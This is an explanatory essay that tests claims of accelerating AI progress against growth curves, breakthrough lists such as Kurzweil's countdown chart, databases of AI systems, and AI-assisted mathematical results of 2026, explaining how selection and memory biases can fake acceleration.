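# Has AI progress followed a hockey-stick curve? Claims of accelerating breakthroughs tested against the record

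## What a hockey-stick curve is, and which claims are being tested

A hockey-stick curve is a line on a graph that runs nearly flat for a long time and then climbs steeply. People often describe the history of artificial intelligence (AI) this way. In the usual telling, researchers made slow progress for decades after founding the field in the 1950s, progress sped up at some point after 2012, and AI systems now speed up AI development by helping to build their successors.

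A steep line at the right-hand edge of a graph is poor evidence for these claims, because many steady processes look like hockey sticks on ordinary axes. The claims require evidence of acceleration, meaning a rise in the rate of progress, and not just fast progress at an unchanged rate. Telling the two apart takes a little mathematics.

### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its percentage rate and doubling time stay fixed. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the level, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Sigmoid (or logistic) growth looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point at half its ceiling and then levels off, forming an S. All four curves in the table start at 1.

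| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Sigmoid (ceiling of 100) | Hyperbolic (infinite at year 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 14 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 84 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic column, which follows the formula 10/(10 − *t*), looks the least remarkable in the table for most of the decade. Its first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and each later one half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe how AI could in principle grow like this. AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. They add that in finite natural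 systems, frictions typically lower growth rates long before the infinite point, which turns the curve into an S.

The sigmoid is hard to tell from an exponential early on. At year 4 it stands at 14 against the exponential's 16, a gap that noisy data would easily hide, but by year 8 it is lower by a factor of more than three. The forum post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* compares several curves that start out alike and differ only in how soon the slowdown sets in, including one with no slowdown at all until it starts suddenly. Early data can't distinguish them. The claim that "every exponential turns into a sigmoid" is therefore true enough of physical things, but it doesn't predict when the turn will come. The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes should use the time since it last changed as the median guess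 for how long it will keep its shape. For AI, counting from 2019, that would be about seven more years.

Growth can also be exponential while the daily increases are still small. *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine by the statistician Richard Stevens and colleagues, uses the first covid-19 wave in the UK as its example. The running total of reported cases rose from 11 on 23 February 2020 to 12,647 on 23 March. New cases each day averaged about 22% of the existing total, which gives a doubling time of just under three days. At the end of February this meant no more than a dozen new cases a day, though the growth was already as exponential as it was in the weeks that followed.

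Comparing a "before" with an "after", as in "AI could barely label a photograph in 2010, and look at it now", doesn't show which type of growth occurred. The Laboratorium's *Today's Usage Gripe* (2006) points out that almost any function fits two data points, one small and one large.

### Why an exponential has no knee

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose charts of technological change did much to spread the hockey-stick picture, wrote that exponential growth goes almost unnoticed until the "knee of the curve" and then becomes explosive. A blogger who had reached page 10 of Kurzweil's 2005 book objected in the post *Singularity is near* (2005) that "Exponential curves do not have knees."

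If a quantity doubles every year, its value five years from now is 2^(*t*+5) = 32 × 2^*t*. Waiting five years therefore multiplies every value on the graph by 32, and rescaling the vertical axis to match gives exactly the same picture as before. The curve always appears to bend shortly before the present. *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* shows this by dividing a single exponential into 20-year windows between 2000 and 2100, each of which looks like the moment when growth took off. Over a longer window, the near future looks flat and growth seems to take off only in the 2090s.

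On a logarithmic axis, multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential curve therefore becomes a straight line whose slope is its growth rate. A hyperbolic curve still bends upward on this axis, and a sigmoid levels off.

In a comment on the 2005 post, Keith Duggar pointed out that an exponential does have a built-in scale, its doubling time, but no special date. Another commenter, Mark, suggested that people who talk about a knee mean the moment when a technology begins to affect most people's daily lives. For chatbots, that moment came soon after late 2022. But a quantity that grows at a constant rate will also eventually cross such a threshold, so crossing it is not evidence that the rate has changed.

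*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on tests by the AI evaluator METR, gives growth of roughly 3 times a year before 2024 and 10 times a year more recently for the length of task that AI models can complete. These rates correspond to doubling about every 7 months and every 3.6 months. A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times a year and about 35 times in three years. One that doubles every 3.6 months grows 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10 times a year and about 1,000 times in three years. Plotted separately on ordinary axes, both are hockey sticks. On a logarithmic axis both are straight lines, the second nearly twice as steep as the first, and neither is accelerating, because its growth rate is constant. Acceleration would be a move from the slower rate to the faster one. Two years at the slower rate followed by one at the faster would multiply the quantity by about 109, compared with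 35 for three years at the slower rate.

### Models, benchmarks and breakthroughs

Recent AI models are large networks of simple connected units that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the output is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. One form of it relies on answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Training compute is the amount of calculation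 all this uses, which researchers count in single additions and multiplications. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems.

"Breakthrough" has at least three meanings, and lists of AI breakthroughs tend to mix them.

"Breakthrough" can mean a new method in AI, a performance milestone, or a discovery in another field made with AI. The standard example of a new method is the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, which uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the most relevant parts of an input. One performance milestone came in July 2025, when models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. As a discovery in another field, Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force added, can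 produce infinite values in a finite time.

The numbers of new methods, milestones and discoveries need not rise and fall together. A method is an input to progress, and its value may become clear only years later. A milestone depends on someone having set the test. A discovery depends on how many people apply AI to open problems, as well as on how good the AI is. Progress can also continue without breakthrough methods. Researchers have steadily cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and Genewein and colleagues attribute most of that gain to many small changes and only a minor part to rare inventions like the transformer.

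### A short history

The field took its name from a 1955 funding proposal by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested that ten men spend two months of 1956 on making machines use language, form abstractions "and improve themselves", and expected a significant advance in that one summer. Such promises attracted government money and later drove it away. American funding for machine translation dried up after a damning report in 1966, and conventional histories blame a British report of 1973 for the first "AI winter", a time when money and confidence collapsed. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes that this winter happened. His *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, shows that membership of the main American computing society's AI group nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, from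 1,241 to 3,500. The later winter is undisputed. In the 1980s companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, then found that maintaining the rules also required costly specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in the same magazine, describes the result as a two-decade slump. Conference attendance peaked in 1986, bottomed out around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to the magazine's *Between the Booms*. Technical work continued through the slump, often under other names. By 1996, neural networks from Bell Labs were reading handwritten digits in commercial cheque-processing machines.

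Neural networks revived the field. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a neural network they ran on cheap graphics chips. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, soon drew more investment than expert systems ever had. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. During 2025 and 2026 developers increasingly sold models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In 2026 an engineer used agents to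 translate a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

### The three claims

The oldest claim is that AI progress was slow from the field's beginning until roughly 2010 and has been fast since. Max Roser gives a version of it in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), using training compute as the measure. For about six decades, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every 20 months; from about 2010, it doubled roughly every six months. Compute is an input, so supporting the claim about AI itself would require a measure of performance that covers several decades and whose doubling time shortened around 2010 and stayed short. A performance record that forms a straight line through 2012 on a logarithmic axis would count against the claim.

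The AI winters are weaker evidence here than they seem, because funding and attention collapsed but performance may have kept improving at the same pace. Roser also warns that researchers' choice of when to start a test can make progress look like it is accelerating. AI took more than a decade to approach human scores in handwriting and speech recognition and only a few years in newer tasks, but if researchers had started testing language understanding much earlier, progress there would look far slower.

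The next claim, which covers a much shorter period, is that progress was already fast in 2022 and 2023 and became faster around 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024. From then on, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model, rose about 90% faster than before. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models.

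Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a sensible way to check this, which is to fit several shapes to the record, including one straight line, two separate straight lines and a hyperbola, and see which best predicts data left out of the fit. The claim of acceleration is stronger if two lines predict better than one on several independent measures, with the break at about the same date on each, and weaker if a single line predicts just as well. A break found only in mathematics and coding, where reinforcement learning can use checkable answers, would support only a narrower claim. Two lines would mean that the rate of progress rose once and then held steady, while a hyperbola would mean that the rate keeps rising.

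The newest and most consequential claim is that progress has sped up again since late 2025 because AI now does much of the work of AI research. The AI company Anthropic has written a threshold for this into its safety policy. As METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must run twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI's own work rather than extra computing power or other inputs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR puts progress at about twice the historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

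Evidence for this claim has to show both that progress has sped up and that AI caused the speedup. A faster rate is not enough if a surge in computing power or hiring could explain it. Proof that AI writes most of a company's code is not enough either, if the company's models improve no faster as a result. The claim also predicts a large uplift, meaning how many times faster people work with AI than without it. Cotra estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers roughly tenfold to double the overall pace, because progress also depends on computing power. If careful measurements inside the laboratories found an uplift of 1.5, that would count strongly against the claim. It would also count strongly against the claim if AI performed much worse on real work inside the laboratories than its benchmark results suggest, as Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,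 using OpenAI's and Google's own data.

A pace that jumps and then holds steady is harder to interpret, because it looks like a one-off gain but could also come from a process that feeds on itself. Such a process might be expected to keep accelerating, but Cotra argues that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace.

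The baseline also matters. If progress sped up in 2024, before AI contributed much to research, then comparing 2026 with 2023 would credit AI's research contributions with a gain that came from reasoning models. The fair comparison is with the rate already reached by 2025.

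## Counts of breakthroughs from lists and databases

One way to test for acceleration is to list breakthroughs with their dates and check whether the gaps between them shrink. People have done this for AI and for the whole history of the universe, and the gaps usually do shrink. But the gaps on such a list would shrink even if progress were steady, because people remember recent events better than old ones, so they list more of them.

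### The "Countdown to Singularity"

The first chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, centres on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Kurzweil expects that in 2045 machines that design ever better machines will transform human life, a break in history he calls the singularity. Each point on the chart is a milestone in evolution or technology. Its horizontal position shows how long ago the milestone happened, and its height shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. The gaps between milestones shrink from several thousand years between agriculture and the wheel to a few decades between the telephone and the computer.

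Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of the chart's harshest critics. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes how he gathered 302 milestones from timelines by various specialists, looked for clusters of dates, and treated each cluster as one "canonical" milestone. That left 28, from the big bang to the internet. Only 12 of the timelines were independent. One came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, complains that Kurzweil then added the average of 13 of the timelines as another source and boasted of 15 independent ones.

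Modis also assumes that all 28 milestones are about equally important, defining importance as the change a milestone introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. He therefore calculates the change from each milestone, without measuring it, by dividing a constant by the time until the next. By this formula, the cluster around 1950 (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy) brought 2.7 times as much change as the industrial revolution, only because the next milestone came 45 years later rather than 123.

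The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In *The Singularity*, a 2005 post for Washington Monthly, Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a plot with two logarithmic axes can't validly be extended, and that his was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. For trends that continue into the future, he used charts with an ordinary time axis, such as one showing how long the public took to adopt the telephone, television and mobile phone.

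This is a fair point, since a logarithmic axis showing "years before the present" never reaches the present, let alone the future. But a chart that can't be extended isn't a countdown to anything. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) treats Drum's extension as a little unfair, but still objects that the chart's title plainly suggests there is something special about our time.

Modis extrapolated formally by fitting a curve on which each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before. He calls this exponential, which is correct per milestone, but over time the growth is hyperbolic because each gap is less than half the previous one. The fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year after that. Modis also gives a milder version of the problem, which is that the pattern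 requires more milestones in 2025 than in the entire twentieth century. His list has three for that century, so 2025 alone would have needed at least four events on the scale of the internet. AI's gold-medal scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad were not on that scale.

Modis prefers an S-curve, which puts the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. This forecast is no more trustworthy than the other forecast, because both rest on the same 28 entries. The same chapter used S-curves to predict that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off for some years at 33% of the population, but usage passed that level long ago.

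### The list-maker effect

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, saw Kurzweil present charts like this in 2000 and wondered whether he was choosing points that fitted the curve. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, shows how easily one could argue the opposite by plotting Sputnik, the Apollo programme, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, which would make space exploration appear to be dying out. Lanier also recalled that when he was growing up in the 1960s, the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements that followed seemed to be converging on a moral singularity in about 1969. That singularity didn't come, even though the events would have fitted well on a chart like Kurzweil's.

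The problem can arise even when nobody picks points to suit a theory. Technology Liberation Front imagined drawing Kurzweil's chart in 1906. The list might include the printing press (450 years earlier), the steam engine (200), the railway (100), the telegraph (70), the telephone (30) and radio (12). The gaps shrink, which would seem to put the singularity around 1945. Technology Liberation Front thought charts drawn in 1806, 1856 or 1956 would show the same pattern, because people know and care less about a period the further back it lies.

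A small simulation shows how strong this effect can be. It assumes that one important invention appears every year, and that a list-maker includes all of those from the past 10 years, half of those from 10 to 20 years ago, a quarter of those from 20 to 40 years ago, and so on, halving the share each time the inventions' age doubles.

| Years ago | Inventions that appeared | Share on the list | Entries | Entries per decade | Period, for a list made in 2000 | Period, for a list made in 1900 |
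|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10 | all | 10 | 10 | 1990–2000 | 1890–1900 |
| 10–20 | 10 | 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 1980–1990 | 1880–1890 |
| 20–40 | 20 | 1/4 | 5 | 2.5 | 1960–1980 | 1860–1880 |
| 40–80 | 40 | 1/8 | 5 | 1.25 | 1920–1960 | 1820–1860 |
| 80–160 | 80 | 1/16 | 5 | 0.63 | 1840–1920 | 1740–1820 |
| 160–320 | 160 | 1/32 | 5 | 0.31 | 1680–1840 | 1580–1740 |
| 320–640 | 320 | 1/64 | 5 | 0.16 | 1360–1680 | 1260–1580 |

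On this list, the rate of invention is 64 times as high in the latest decade as in the oldest period, although the true rate never changed. In a list made in 2000, the take-off seems to happen in the 1990s. A list made the same way in 1900 would have shown an identical take-off in the 1890s. The 1890s would have ten entries on the 1900 list but, on average, less than one on the 2000 list.

An anonymous blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), derives Kurzweil's straight line from the way people draw very long timelines. They often put 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago at equal distances and then spread their events evenly along the line. Each event is then *r* times as far back as the next, for some fixed *r*. An event *t* years ago is followed by one *t*/*r* years ago, so the gap between them, *t*(1 − 1/*r*), is always the same fraction of *t*. Kurzweil's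 chart shows gaps that are proportional to age in this way. On Modis's list, each entry is on average about 2.2 times as far back as the next. Modis had also looked for his clusters on a logarithmic time scale, where older buckets cover more years. One entry includes the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, the first trees and the first insects.

Grouping events together also affects the recent end of the chart. Kurzweil counts the telephone, electricity and radio as one event, and Technology Liberation Front points out that splitting them into three, about 15 years apart, would break the chart's line. The post suggests that major inventions may have arrived roughly every 15 to 20 years since the industrial revolution, without accelerating.

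Modis concedes most of this in an "Afterthought" to his chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either. He writes that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern in his milestones.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converts each gap between milestones into a rate and finds that the rates follow the formula 2.054/(2029 − year). The formula gives about one milestone per millennium in the year 29, one per century in 1829, and a singularity in 2029. The curve is a hyperbola, and Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling it exponential. The fit has an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect. Korotayev adds that Alexander Panov compiled a similar list from entirely different sources,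 without knowing of Modis's, and reached very similar conclusions.

The fit is less impressive than it sounds. The rates on the list span about eight powers of ten, and on a logarithmic scale that long, a formula that missed every rate by a factor of two would still have an R² of about 0.98. The date 2029 also depends on the last few entries, because counting back from 2000 instead would make almost no difference for the older ones. Most importantly, the list-maker effect would also produce a rate inversely proportional to the distance in time from roughly the present. Panov's list rules out copying, but the two list-makers lived at the same time and may have remembered the past in the same way.

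Technology clearly advances faster today than it did in the Stone Age. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* suggests that population growth could account for much of the speed-up over the past two thousand years, at a rate of about two breakthroughs per century per billion people. But a milestone list would look much the same whether or not the speed-up was real.

### Lists of insights and systems in AI

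The most careful attempt to list new methods in AI comes from the Median Group, a research group that modelled major insights as arriving at a constant rate. In 2018 it assembled a list of major technical insights in the history of the field. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a later post, quotes the definition of insights as fundamental advances in understanding that allow "improvements in capacity without increase in resources expended". Using more computing power doesn't count. According to a review of forecasting models by Epoch AI, a discovery had to be at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 network design that can carry information across long sequences. The Median Group fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945, with no bend in 2012 or at any other date.

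The group used the line to forecast when human-level AI will arrive. Its model starts from a guess at the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found, and assumes that the rest will arrive at the same pace. This gave a 4% chance of such AI by 2030 and a 15% chance by 2100. The forecasting site Metaculus turned the assumption of linear growth into a question for forecasters. Epoch AI's staff gave the model a weight of 0.03 out of 1 when they averaged five forecasting models. They wrote in their review that the pace should fall if researchers found the easy insights first, but that growing investment may raise it.

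A straight line is more interesting here than it would be elsewhere, because the list-maker effect ought to have bent it upward. Perhaps a high bar works the other way, since a new idea needs years to prove that it belongs beside the LSTM, and this thins out the recent end of the list. Or perhaps insights really did arrive steadily. If so, they arrived steadily in a field that was growing fast. AI Impacts, a research group, found that attendance at the largest AI conferences rose by an average of 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. Attendance is a rough proxy for the number of researchers, but if the two grew together, a constant flow of insights means about 17% fewer insights per researcher each year. (Why ideas might need ever more effort is a matter for the theory of research growth.)

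The straight line is evidence against a hockey stick in new methods, but it is much weaker evidence about performance, because the definition excludes by design any gains from the rapid growth in training compute.

42neurons' newsletter item *AI innovation acceleration over time* reports growth from 3 AI breakthroughs in 1950 to 204 in 2022 and 420 in 2024, and concludes that the field is growing exponentially. It credits data from the European Commission and Epoch AI but doesn't specify whether the figures are annual counts or running totals. If they are annual, the count grew by an average of about 7% a year from 1950 to 2024, and by 43% a year from 2022 to 2024. If they are running totals, developers produced 216 breakthroughs in 2023 and 2024, more than in all previous years combined.

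The count is probably a running total. Our World in Data republishes Epoch AI's records, and its *Share of AI systems by domain* explains that the counts from 1950 onward add each year's systems to those of all previous years. A running total is a poor way to look for acceleration because it keeps rising even when new entries become rarer. Epoch AI also calls the entries notable systems or milestone models, not breakthroughs, and each one is a system that somebody built, such as GPT-2 or the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

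To be included in Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by domain* (2025), a system must have an explicit learning component, show experimental results and advance the state of the art. It must also meet at least one of four other criteria: a paper with more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in the state of the art, or deployment in a notable context. Epoch AI says these criteria are harder to apply to systems from 2020 onward, "so we fall back to a subjective selection". The steepest part of the curve therefore falls almost entirely in the years when the criteria were loosest.

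Epoch AI's database has no entries for 15 of the 36 years from 1950 to 1985. Much of the best-known AI work in those years was on hand-written expert systems, which a rule that requires learning would leave out. BenchCouncil, a benchmarking organisation, includes two of these systems, Dendral (1965) and XCON (1978), in its own list of AI achievements. The rule is sensible for Epoch AI, which built the database to study trends in machine learning, but it flattens the early part of any hockey-stick curve drawn from the data.

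The counts for past years also change. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of AI systems by domain* (2025), last updated in August 2025, lists no data for 1976, while the annual series from January 2026 does. One extra system from the 1970s hardly affects the curve, but it is a reminder that the early counts depend on how hard people have looked.

A single recent idea can produce many entries. Our World in Data's *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years* attributes the rise in language systems mainly to the transformer. A list of systems can count each notable model that uses the transformer as a separate breakthrough, whereas a list of methods counts the transformer once. Adding up the domains in Our World in Data's breakdown by subject inflates the total further, because a system that works in several domains is counted in each.

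### More discoveries, less progress

Even a complete list with perfect dates could mislead, because a count treats large and small discoveries alike. Suppose discoveries come after gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, while their sizes, in some unit of knowledge, are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Discovery | Arrives at time | Gap before it | Discoveries per unit of time | Size | Knowledge gained per unit of time |
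|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1/3 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 1/5 | 5 | 1/16 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1/6 | 6 | 1/32 | 0.19 |

The last column is the size of each discovery divided by the gap before it. By the end of the table, discoveries come six times as fast as at the start, but knowledge grows less than a fifth as fast. If the pattern continues, the number of discoveries grows almost exactly exponentially and reaches 82 by time 5, while total knowledge never exceeds 2.

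A minimum size for a "breakthrough" only helps if people stick to it. With a minimum of 1/16, the first five discoveries qualify, each after a shorter wait than the last, and an observer at time 2.4 sees a clear acceleration. The sixth is too small, so breakthroughs suddenly stop unless someone lowers the minimum to 1/32, in which case the acceleration continues. The shrinkage is obvious in this example, but if each discovery were only 1% smaller than the last, hardly anyone would notice the standard slipping. Knowledge would really speed up for the first hundred or so discoveries and slow down afterwards.

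Lists of breakthroughs don't record how big each one was. Citation counts are the usual substitute, but they are a bad one. On BenchCouncil's list, the paper for Cyc, a huge project to write down common-sense knowledge, has 560 citations, while the paper for *k*-means, a simple method for sorting data into groups, has 18,533. It would be odd to conclude that *k*-means mattered 33 times as much. Citations measure how many later researchers found a paper useful to mention, which depends on how many later researchers there were.

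The same entry shows that a breakthrough's date can be ambiguous. BenchCouncil dates *k*-means to 1957, when Stuart Lloyd worked it out at Bell Labs, but the paper it cites appeared in 1982. A chart of AI breakthroughs could therefore place it in either the 1950s or the 1980s. Recognition can take just as long, so any list is missing some recent work whose value nobody has seen yet. This makes recent progress look slower than it was and partly offsets the list-maker effect, though the size of the offset is unknown.

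More researchers will also produce more notable results, even if each achieves no more than before. Conference attendance growing at 21% a year nearly quadruples in seven years. Progress from hiring is real, but it is not evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

Publicity also raises recent counts, since few people announced their work to the world press in 1965. People compiling a list are more likely to consider a well-known system historically important, and Epoch AI's test of deployment in a notable context favours products backed by large companies. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 made headlines long before other researchers had time to build on them, so a list compiled now would rank them largely by reputation.

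### What a better count would need

Compilers of a better count would separate new methods, performance milestones and discoveries made with AI. They would set the rule for what counts in each category before looking at the dates, and apply it to the whole period. They would also have to search the 1970s as thoroughly as the 2020s, which would take the most work.

Memory is harder to correct for. One option is to judge every entry after the same interval, for example by counting only work that specialists considered important ten years after it appeared. This would remove much of the list-maker effect, but it couldn't cover the years since 2016, which are the ones people argue about. Another is to collect surveys of the field written in 1975, 1995 and 2015 and compare how many major advances each listed from the preceding decade. Each survey would be equally close in time to the advances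 it counted, but standards may have differed between surveys and the size of the field certainly did, so the comparison would also need the number of active researchers in each period.

Finally, the count would need a measure of how large each advance is. For a new method, a reasonable measure is how much compute it saves in reaching a given level of performance. With that number for every entry, one could add up the savings for each year without having to decide which entries are breakthroughs.

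## Scientific and mathematical discoveries made with AI

During 2026 the gaps between major mathematical results made with AI shrank from months to days. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, begins the series in May, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result followed in September, and on 6 October the company released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. The twelve days from 20 November brought the Riemann hypothesis, two proofs that VP ≠ VNP, four papers on cryptography and one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. A steady rise in AI's ability could also produce this apparent acceleration.

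### The results of November and December 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from one simple family, lie on a single line. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis and a generalisation of it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge began with a simpler setting and steered the work towards one in which two ideas might combine, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end, according to Alpöge's account as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

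Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks. The formal statement had to express the Riemann hypothesis correctly, the code had to compile, the theorem it proved had to match that statement, and several independently written programs had to accept the proof.

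People will need much longer to understand the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages (Alpöge's first figure, 250,000, was a joke). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers a readable guide to the original hypothesis, but its 22 November draft still left thirteen hypotheses not fully proved.

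VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about the permanent of a square grid of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all products that use one number from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products. A computer can find the determinant of a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for the permanent.

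Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps for some constant *c*, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. This bound eventually exceeds *n*^*k* for every fixed *k*, because *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*). In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes how OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below 2^*n*, which is roughly the number of steps the best known method takes. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and produced the Lean version, and that researchers helped with the presentation. OpenAI's proof also comes with a Lean version.

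The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often different class groups occur. A class group measures how far a number system departs from unique factorisation into primes, which ordinary whole numbers have. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents using an internal version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 proved one case of the conjecture. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems.

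Lattice cryptography protects data with math problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers hope even quantum computers can't solve these problems. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) describes four papers reporting results from an internal Claude model, with proofs in Lean. One gives a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A new panel of cryptographers discussed the results at MIT before Anthropic announced them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack doesn't break the two lattice standards the United States has adopted.

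### Credit and counting

People contributed very different amounts to these discoveries. Alpöge worked with Claude through many rounds of attempts, while almost all of OpenAI's October solutions came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. On 23 November three computer scientists posted a faster method for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. Finding one had been a major open problem for decades. Aaronson reports that they credited OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas and did the checking and simplifying themselves.

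The people involved disagree about who deserves credit for a biological discovery announced in September. Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that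 its biology team couldn't access them.

Someone compiling a list of discoveries could credit this one to AI, credit it to people in Copenhagen, or count it as one discovery made twice. Leaving it out would also be reasonable, since in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. For measuring acceleration, who gets credit matters less than how much sooner the discovery came because of AI. If the Copenhagen team already had it, AI may have saved very little time, even if Claude found it without any help.

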